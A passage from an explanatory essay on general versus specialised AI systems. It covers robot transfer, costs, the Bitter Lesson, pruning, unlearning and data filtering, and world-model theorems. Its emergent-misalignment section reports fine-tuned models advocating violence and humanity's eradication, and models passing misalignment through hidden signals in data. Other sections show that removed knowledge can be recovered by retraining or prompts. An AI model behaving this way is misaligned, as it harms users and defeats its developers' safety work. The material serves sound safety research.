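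The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) found much the same with robots. It pooled data from 22 kinds of robot and trained a small network on the mixture. In laboratories with little data of their own, this network succeeded about 50% more often than one trained on the local data alone. In laboratories with plenty of data, the small network did no better than local training, but a much larger one did. So transfer helps, especially where a task has little data of its own, but a general system needs extra size to keep its breadth from hurting its performance.

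The newest robot results are harder to explain. Language models control robots by writing code, so their robot skill should follow their coding skill. Across 21 models it mostly does, with a rank correlation of 0.81 according to Playground. But Astra is 382 rating points above the level its coding scores predict, which makes its odds of winning a comparison about nine times higher than predicted. Adjusting for general ability as well hardly changes this gap. Playground suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have been training their models specifically for robots, though the public results don't show whether they have. If they have, the best evidence that general skill carries over to robots is partly evidence for task-specific training inside a general model.

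Specialised tools can help or hinder a general system. In tests with earlier models, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller that handled the part they couldn't. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra did worse when it was limited to a menu of ready-made movements. It succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easy object-selection test, but in 90% on a harder version when it could look at the scene and steer the arm more freely, compared with 30% for a classical control program. A fixed list of movements may restrict a general system because, unlike the pretrained controller, it can't adjust to the situation.

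### One large bill or many small ones

If general and specialised systems performed equally well, their costs would still differ. Economies of scope exist when one producer can supply several products for less than separate producers could. A general model has a very large fixed cost, which its developer pays once and spreads over every task. Specialised systems have a smaller fixed cost that recurs for each task, but they cost less per query.

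All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| | General model | Specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Initial development | $100 million | None |
| Setting up each task | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Answering each query | 2 cents | 0.1 cents |

If every task gets ten million queries, setting up and running each task costs $210,000 on the general model and $510,000 on a specialised one. The general model saves $300,000 per task, so it takes 334 tasks to recover the $100 million. With fewer tasks, separate systems are cheaper.

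The break-even point depends heavily on how many queries each task gets. Each query costs 1.9 cents more on the general model, so the general model's saving shrinks with use and disappears at about 26 million queries per task. Above that level, as with a chess website or a spam filter, specialised systems are cheaper however many tasks there are. Toropov paid $5 per episode to run GPT-6 Astra on a robot. At that price, a factory that repeats a movement a million times a year would spend $5 million a year, so it could spend a lot on building a narrower system and still save money.

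Most organisations don't pay the $100 million to build a general model, because they rent one from a developer. Say the developer charges 5 cents per query. For each task, the general model then costs the customer $10,000 plus 5 cents per query, while a specialised one costs $500,000 plus 0.1 cents per query. The two cost the same at ten million queries. The customer can decide on each task separately, so the number of tasks no longer matters.

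Some tasks, however, get far more queries than others. A large company might have 1,000 tasks, where the most common gets a billion queries, the second half as many, the third a third as many, and so on down to a million for the rarest. The top 100 tasks get at least ten million queries each, enough for a specialised system to break even or better. They make up 69% of all queries, which leaves the general model with 900 tasks and 31% of the queries. One could fairly say that the company relies mainly on specialised systems if measured by queries, but on the general model if measured by tasks.

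That division can leave the developer of the general model unable to recover its costs from this customer. The developer earns 3 cents per query above its running costs, or about $225 million if the model handles everything. If the customer moves the 100 busiest tasks to cheaper specialised systems, this falls to about $69 million, less than the model cost to build. The developer must then find more customers or raise its price, which would make the model less affordable for the users who depend on it for rare tasks.

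General models have their clearest advantage on the long tail of rare tasks. For a task that comes up 1,000 times, the specialised system in the example costs $500 per answer and the general one about $10. Many real tasks come up only once, such as reconciling two particular spreadsheets before a meeting this afternoon, and nobody will collect training data for them. In robotics, too, Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual way to teach a robot a skill, in which somebody operates it remotely through the task hundreds of times and a model then learns from the recordings. That effort is reasonable for a factory but absurd for a household that wants a shelf moved.

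Specialising a system takes work that doesn't appear in budgets. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty design decisions, such as the type of network and the training schedule, and that practitioners spend much of their working lives on this tuning. Kriuk also points out that general models still need some of it, since somebody has to choose the prompts and the documents the model sees. Work on a specialised system can also go out of date quickly, as the work on o1-ioi did within about half a year.

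A company that uses specialised systems also has to connect them. Twenty systems make 190 possible pairs. If each link cost $50,000 to build and test, linking every pair would cost $9.5 million, as much as building 19 more systems in the example. Few companies need every link, and a shared data format reduces the number of connections to about 20. But something must still decide which system gets each request and detect when no single system can handle one. A general model is an obvious choice for this. The Mercedes robot already uses a version of this arrangement, with one model following the workflow and another moving the hands.

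On these grounds, the market seems likely to favour general models for variety and specialised ones for volume, though general models could become cheap enough to change that. Playground calculates that if robot skill keeps improving at the pace since September 2026, within a year the top language model would need about $12 and three minutes for each of the hardest tasks, solely because it would fail less often. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would be only about 2.5 times cheaper and faster than now. In the meantime, speed and reliability may matter more than price. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots as tools, says they still have limitations, including slow responses and lower reliability, especially where safety is critical, but predicts that engineers will overcome them.

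### The Bitter Lesson and the pull towards agents

The best-known argument for expecting general approaches to win is Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a field into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later slows. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it, through search or learning, overtakes their programs.

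In chess, massive search won, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In Go, the winning method combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 looks like another case, since a hand-designed selection method lost to strategies that the model had learned for itself.

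But Sutton was writing about methods, and his examples include very narrow systems, such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and could do nothing else. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish a system's method from its range of tasks, and say they agree with Sutton. They argue that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This seems to be the right reading of the essay. Its lesson is that developers should avoid hand-coding what they know, which doesn't settle how many tasks one system should learn. Anyone who uses it to argue for a single general model needs a further premise about transfer between tasks or shared costs.

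Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different prediction in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). A tool AI only answers questions or makes recommendations, and a person decides what to do with its output. An agent AI acts on its own. Some people had proposed tool AIs as the safer choice, but Gwern argued that they would lose out to agents for two reasons.

The first reason is economic. A person who must approve every step is slow and expensive, and cannot keep up in areas such as high-speed trading. Whoever removes the person gains an advantage, which puts pressure on competitors to do the same. The second reason is that agents should become more intelligent, even at answering questions. Thinking involves choosing which data to learn from, which calculation to do next, when to stop, and whether to look something up or run an experiment. A system that learns to make those choices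 well will outperform one that follows a fixed procedure. The hospital that bought labels near the question was doing a simple version of this, and o3 does a more advanced version when it writes a second program to check its first.

Gwern's economic argument has held up well, since companies now sell language models as agents that write and run code. It is weaker where errors are serious or the law requires a person to sign off, as in medicine, because customers are paying partly for that person's approval. The argument also concerns agency rather than breadth, and a trading program can act quickly and independently while knowing only about prices. In practice, though, agency and breadth tend to go together. An agent that can choose any tool benefits from knowing what many tools are for, and a general model with access to a computer can pick up a new task without anyone building a new system.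 Competition could therefore push a company that began with a narrow tool towards a system that acts more freely and knows more.

### The case for specialisation

The opposing case, for specialised systems, has grown stronger as companies have used language models for routine jobs. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, observe that most of the calls an AI agent makes to its model are repetitive and narrow, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. They estimate that a model with seven billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. After examining three open-source agents, they judged that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls. They propose using small specialised models by default and a large one only when necessary, much like the company with 1,000 tasks. These percentages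 are estimates, however, and the researchers work at Nvidia, which sells chips for both small and large models.

Experiments support the claim that small models can be good enough. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten small open models on each of 31 tasks, making 310 specialised models. On average, these scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 and 34 points higher than the same models before fine-tuning. GPT-4 still did better on some of the broader tasks, such as writing Python. The specialised versions differ from one another only by small add-on files, so a single graphics processor can serve 25 of them. That removes much of the $500,000 set-up cost assumed in the example above. But each specialised model began as a general one and inherited its knowledge, so this method makes specialisation cheap but does not produce models with narrow knowledge.

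Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and argue that the whole field should aim for specialisation. They want AI research to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any important task, including some that people cannot do at all. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns a new skill rather than by a checklist of skills it already has.

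Their argument for specialisation rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which, for the reasons discussed earlier, gives it little support. Negative transfer is a better reason. When a network has too little capacity for all its tasks, or the tasks push its weights in different directions, training on one task makes it worse at another, as happened with the 100 languages. They also cite biology, where a species that does tolerably well in many habitats is rarely the best adapted to any of them, and markets, where firms that fall below the required standard disappear. Finally, they note that planning is intractable in the worst case, but an agent that deals with only one kind of environment can avoid much of the difficulty by exploiting that environment's regularities.

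Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would be unlikely to beat a specialist at either. However, a general system could match the specialists if it developed specialised parts internally. Many large language models already have such parts. In a mixture-of-experts design, the network sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sections, which saves computing and reduces the competition between tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as support for their argument, and from an engineering standpoint it is. For a buyer or a regulator, though, the product is still one general system that can do many things. If specialisation can happen inside a single model, its technical benefits are no longer a reason to prefer separate models.

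The same is true of their preference for adaptability. A system that could quickly learn any important task would be general by most definitions, including the one used here, since people could direct it to do a wide range of things. They disagree with the rest of the field mainly about whether a model should have all its skills at the start or acquire them as needed.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum post written for a prize on AI forecasts, bets that 1,000 separate narrow networks would outperform one general system at any real business or military objective, given equal data, compute and memory. This would be a more literal test of narrow systems, but the post gives no experiment to support the bet. Equal resources are the right condition for such a test, and almost none of the published comparisons meet it. The existing evidence suggests that the answer would depend on the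 tasks. Separate networks should do better when the tasks have plenty of data and little in common, while a shared network should do better when the tasks are related and each has little data, as in the example of the hospital with a thousand diseases.

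## Can a narrow system be made from a general one?

A developer can train a general model to do one job and perform badly at everything else, but much of the model's earlier knowledge usually stays in the network, and a little retraining can bring it back. Leaving a subject out of the training data works much better. But the experiments that did this produced general models that lacked one subject, whereas a narrow system would have to leave out every subject but one.

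Developers could train a system broadly and then remove what its job does not need. This might give them the benefits of broad training, like those in the parity experiment, without its risks. There are four main ways to try this.

| Method | What the developer does | What should be missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Deletes neurons or other parts of a trained network | Skills that depended on those parts |
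| Distillation | Trains a second network to copy the first one's outputs on chosen material | Whatever the copied outputs do not reveal |
| Unlearning | Trains the finished network further, so that it does badly on unwanted material | The ability to use that material |
| Data filtering | Deletes unwanted text before training starts | Knowledge found only in that text |

The obvious test is to ask the resulting model about the unwanted subject. A low score could mean the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer shows it. Researchers also run relearning tests, in which they train the model on the unwanted subject and measure how quickly it improves. If it improves much faster than a network that never saw the subject, it had kept some of what it learned.

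### Deleting neurons

Narrowing a network would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues checked whether this was true of small networks that had learned two families of parity problems. Each family had three simple problems, on three bits each, and a harder one that combined all nine bits. They aimed to keep a network's ability to solve the first family's hard problem and remove its ability to solve the second's.

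The researchers switched off one neuron at a time, measured how much this changed the error on the wanted problem, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. Performance soon fell, but 1,000 more steps of training on the wanted problem could restore it. That is too few steps to learn the problem from scratch, so the network must have kept part of the mechanism. But even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted skill could survive, a little training often brought back some of the unwanted skill too. How much the two skills overlapped varied with the networks' random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill for good.

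Preparing the network first worked better. Michaud and colleagues trained it for another 10,000 steps on the wanted problem alone, while minimising

L + λ · Σ ‖θ_g‖.

L is the error on the wanted problem. For each neuron g, θ_g is the vector of its weights, and ‖θ_g‖ is the length of that vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. λ, here 0.001, sets the strength of the penalty. This group-sparsity penalty is larger when a skill is spread over many neurons. The lengths sum to 2 for one neuron of length 2 and to 4 for four neurons of length 1, although the squared weights sum to 4 in both cases. A neuron that serves only the unwanted problem does nothing to reduce L, so the penalty shrinks its weights towards zero. After applying this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

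They then compared ways of making small specialised networks for more natural tasks. The first task was to recognise only the even digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7% accurate on all ten digits. Each specialised network had to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning the general network took fewer training examples than distilling it or training a small network from scratch. The other two methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

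The second task was to predict the next piece of text in Python programs. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, and found that a short period of training on Python could recover the lost performance even after they removed 80% of the neurons in the pruned layers. The resulting model substantially outperformed models of the same size that were trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model on the same amount of data. Simple pruning followed by retraining was more efficient than using the group-sparsity penalty. These comparisons exclude the compute used to train the general model, so they apply to developers who already have one.

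The Llama experiment also showed that, after enough retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to cut out unwanted knowledge. The method had not found a separate set of Python neurons to keep, and random deletion has no particular tendency to remove knowledge of Roman history. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that they did not test the digit or Python networks outside their tasks, so nobody knows how much other knowledge these smaller networks had lost.

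Whether pruning could work cleanly depends on what a model's general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if a model is a large collection of task-specific circuits, developers should in principle be able to transfer only the ones they need. If its ability comes from a single unified algorithm, it may be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

### Same behaviour, different knowledge

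Unlearning keeps the network's neurons but changes what they do. In one common version, the developer trains the network to lower its error on material it should keep and raise its error on material it should forget. Other versions push its predictions on the unwanted material towards random guesses, or scramble its internal activity when it processes that material.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this could work even in ideal conditions. They trained one network on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only network's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they later trained both networks on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, which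 suggests it had kept some knowledge of Korean that tests of its outputs would have missed.

A third network started from random weights and learned to copy the same English-only outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network did. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the aim was to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. Networks can therefore behave almost identically while one holds far more hidden knowledge, depending on the weights it started from. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly explains that retraining reverses unlearning because models learn to suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it.

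In practice, a developer has no English-only network to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual network and distilled the result into a fresh one. The fresh network resisted relearning much better than the unlearned original, and in some cases nearly as well as a network trained on filtered data. Its resistance still depended on the quality of the unlearning. In arithmetic, one method left the original network with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, while another left it with 80% and 1.3%. The distilled copy made with the first method was less resistant.

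Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one. Their method sets the weights to

(1 − α) · (unlearned weights) + αβ · (random noise)

and then repairs the network by distillation. When α is 0, nothing changes, and when α is 1, only noise remains. The number β sets the size of the noise. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of perfect data filtering with 60–80% of the computing, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the data.

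The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model with two billion parameters. It made relearning harder but also lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by nearly 5%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model originally learned from.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

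If a network never learned a subject, there is no knowledge of it to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removing training data about areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

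The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but much worse on the sensitive biology. In the harder of two tests, where a model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they scored no better than chance. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the best existing safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

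The retraining used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training, so the experiment does not show how much a determined user could restore with a much larger effort. The filtered models could also use the missing facts when somebody supplied them in the prompt, as a search tool would. Adding a second safeguard blocked this, but no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested could withstand both retraining and supplied documents. Anyone who relies on filtering must therefore also control what information the model can access.

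Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was only about 30 times. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse in more distant subjects, and the filtering became more effective as the models grew.

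The differences were smaller for relearning. To reach normal performance on medical text, a model with token-level filtering needed 13 times as much retraining as a model after unlearning, while a model with whole-document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. So the 7,000-fold figure describes how little the model had learned rather than how hard it would be to teach it.

Filtering depends on recognising the unwanted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Their own method keeps the text. It reserves certain neurons for the unwanted subject before training, lets text labelled with that subject change only those neurons, and deletes the neurons after training. This solves Michaud and colleagues' problem with pruning,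 because the developer decides in advance where the unwanted skill will be. In a test on networks that learned English and Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also mainly changed the reserved neurons, so the method could tolerate labelling mistakes.

Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to normal.

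| How they removed biology | Text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Reserving neurons, then deleting them | 92 million tokens |

The reserved-neuron method matched the strictest filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge. All these models are small by current standards. The methods are hard to test on large ones because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, experiments on the main training stage are expensive and slow to give results.

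### When narrow training has broad effects

Most developers specialise a general model by fine-tuning it on examples of the job, which isn't meant to remove anything from the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" of behaviour around capabilities that remain intact. One might still expect the new behaviour to appear only when the model is doing that job.

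In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a general model on a narrow task may also change its behavior elsewhere. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they usually ask a model a small set of open questions and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

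Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with 44 questions. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields. Wrong answers from every field produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

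Learning theory helps explain why this can happen. If every training example is about cars, then "give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice about everything" fit the data equally well. The developer wants the first rule, but the outcome depends on which rule the training process reaches more easily. Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, meaning that it fits the data with a smaller change to the network and holds up better when the weights shift slightly.

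In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by training one model on a set of risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate changed during training. None of the 29 schedules they report produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the narrow task, the more misaligned it became on other questions. The search was limited, so it does not prove that a narrow solution cannot be found.

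The size and reach of the effect are in dispute. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reproduced it in 12 combinations of model and training data and found that it spread unevenly. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

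*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and calls the phenomenon considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that the damage is easy to reverse. Domingues and colleagues responded to such problems with a larger test of 3,202 questions on eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of training data. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so the bad answers were responsible. However, models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

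One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from its broad training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation that became more active in misaligned models. When they artificially strengthened single features in models that had been behaving well, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. Li and colleagues reject this explanation because models they instructed to play an evil character did not show the same pattern of distance. If this explanation is even partly right, narrow training can have broad effects because the model has broad knowledge, and a network trained only on car manuals would have no such character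 to strengthen.

Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad advice. But Zhang and colleagues also used real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum as training data, and found that even the top-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Developers can also pass misalignment from one model to another without noticing. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code and then generated lists of numbers. Training another model on those lists could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

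### Narrow in knowledge or only in behaviour?

Fine-tuning and ordinary unlearning at most narrow the behaviour a model displays. Data filtering, reserved neurons and distillation into a fresh network can make a model truly ignorant of a subject, at least at sizes up to several billion parameters. But a model that knows no medicine or Korean still knows about law, computers and people. To make a narrow coding system by filtering, a developer would have to remove nearly everything except code from the training data. That amounts to training a narrow system from scratch, which gives up the advantages of breadth.

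Distillation might avoid this dilemma. A new network could learn one job by copying a broadly trained one, without training on its outputs on other subjects. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that much of the unwanted knowledge would not transfer. But Michaud and colleagues found that, for Python, pruning gave better results than distillation with the same amount of data. This gives developers a practical reason to start from the general model's weights, even though hidden knowledge survives in them.

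Strategic awareness, a system's knowledge of its own situation and of how power over the world would affect its goals, is the knowledge that matters most for the safety argument. It is also among the hardest to remove, because it doesn't have its own vocabulary as a school subject does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Some dangerous skills are also closely tied to useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, and treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other. A coding assistant that knew nothing about how attackers break into computers would be safer in one respect but worse at writing secure code.

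## Does doing a task well require a world model?

Removing knowledge from a system is useful only if the system can do its job without that knowledge. A system with a single goal often can, because the best way to act may be the same whatever the details of the environment. But an agent that succeeds at many goals in one environment, each taking many steps, must have learned how that environment responds to its actions. The environment may be as small as a game board, so this doesn't mean every capable system needs broad knowledge of the world.

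Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and even ordinary policies among the things called world models. The theorems below mostly use the term strictly, to mean a table of transition probabilities accurate to within a known error.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the main result. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The delivery cart does not meet the last condition, because delivering on a low battery strands it for good. So suppose somebody now tows a stranded cart back to the charger.

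The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth n is the number of simple goals in it. Two or more sequences can be joined by "or", and the agent may then choose which to attempt.

The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

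Suppose an observer wants to know P, the probability that a delivery on a charged battery leaves it low. The observer can't look inside the cart or watch it drive around, but can give it goals and see its first action. The observer offers it a choice between two bets:

- Start by delivering. Then make ten deliveries on a charged battery, of which at most k leave it low.
- Start by recharging. Then make ten deliveries on a charged battery, of which more than k leave it low.

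The first action commits the cart to one bet. After that, the cart can't influence how many deliveries drain the battery, so which bet is better depends only on P. The observer repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If P is 0.2, the chance of at most one drained battery is 38%, and of at most two, 68%. A perfect agent therefore takes the "more than k" bet at k = 1 and the "at most k" bet at k = 2. It switches at two out of ten, so the observer estimates P as 0.2. Any agent with a failure rate below 39% would have to switch at the same point.

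Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces the full table of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning such a policy is equivalent, in terms of information, to learning a world model.

### How accurate the model must be

An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. Let N be the number of attempts in each bet, and k* the value of k at which the agent switches. Because the agent's failure rate is limited, the number of drained batteries must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being at most k*, and likewise of being at least k*. This number has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P). By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how likely a random number is to fall far from its mean, k* is therefore within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of NP.

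The observer estimates P as k*/N. A bet with N attempts has depth n = 2N + 1, so the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.011 at n = 5,001. The error is small even for a poor agent if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, but the error at n = 5,001 is still at most 0.032.

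The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 can be as large as 0.0067, more than six times P. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence and contain almost no information about accidents that happen once in a thousand attempts.

The agent only needs to handle about N bets for each transition probability, where N is the number of attempts per bet, rather than every conceivable goal. But an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so with 25 attempts per bet the observer would use about 50,000 goals. Few people would call an agent that can handle that many goals narrow, at least within its own environment.

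Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment of that size, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and used a simpler set of bets to recover the transition probabilities. The average errors were as follows.

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
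|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of about 50, longer goals hardly helped, but more training still did. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ.

If the average error covers every entry in the table, as the paper describes it, the tables recovered from the least-trained agents were less accurate than a table filled with zeros. The probabilities of an action's 20 possible outcomes add up to 1, so the average entry is 0.05, and a table of zeros would have an average error of 0.05. The agents also learned an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it is not evidence that agents trained without a model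 acquire one anyway.

### One goal reveals very little

The original cart, which stays stranded permanently once it is stranded, shows how little an agent with only one goal needs to know. Let p be the probability that a delivery drains a charged battery, q the probability that delivering on a low battery strands the cart, and r the probability that an attempt to recharge works. In the original example, p was 0.2 and both q and r were 1.

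The policy "deliver when charged, recharge when low" earns an average of r/(r + p) points per step. A cart that keeps delivering on a low battery averages zero points in the long run, and so does one that never delivers. The policy is therefore the best one for every value of p, provided that q and r are above zero. A designer who wrongly believed that p was 0.9 would build the same cart as one who knew it was 0.2, so nobody could work out p from the policy.

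Some goals require the cart to know more. If it had to choose between a safe route and a risky shortcut, the right choice would depend on how risky the shortcut was. Even then, the cart would only need to know whether the risk was above or below some threshold.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information a policy that is optimal for one reward carries about its environment. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, and that the observer initially considers all possible environments equally likely. The amount of information, in bits, is exactly the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

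The proof uses the fact that if two actions swapped their effects in one state, the best policy would swap them there too. Each possible policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion policies, so learning which one is optimal provides 46 bits of information about the environment. The full table of transition probabilities contains 1,900 independent numbers, and recording each to four binary digits would take 7,600 bits.

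*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* describes a debate about what agents learn by maximising reward. Some researchers expect a good internal model to emerge as a by-product, while others expect reward to preserve only what the policy needs. An optimal policy for a single reward needs only a tiny part of the model, which supports the second view. An agent may still learn more than it needs, especially if it began as a general model.

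### Agents that look only one step ahead

An agent can pursue many goals without a world model if all the goals are short enough. Richens and colleagues also considered a myopic agent that can pursue any goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". They proved that even if the agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy gives no bound on any individual transition probability.

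In an environment where every action has the same effect, no action is better than another, so any policy is optimal, and the shared transition probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who knows only the policy can't rule out such an environment.

An observer can still learn a little from the myopic cart's policy. If the cart chooses to deliver when its goal is a low battery, the observer learns that delivering is at least as likely to drain the battery as recharging is. The observer can rank the actions by this likelihood but can't estimate the probability for any of them. The longer bets made such estimates possible because the agent had to compare an event's frequency with a chosen threshold.

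The theorem shows that a myopic agent doesn't need a detailed world model, though it could still have one. This gives some formal support for using a short planning horizon to limit what a system has to learn, however many tasks it performs.

### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

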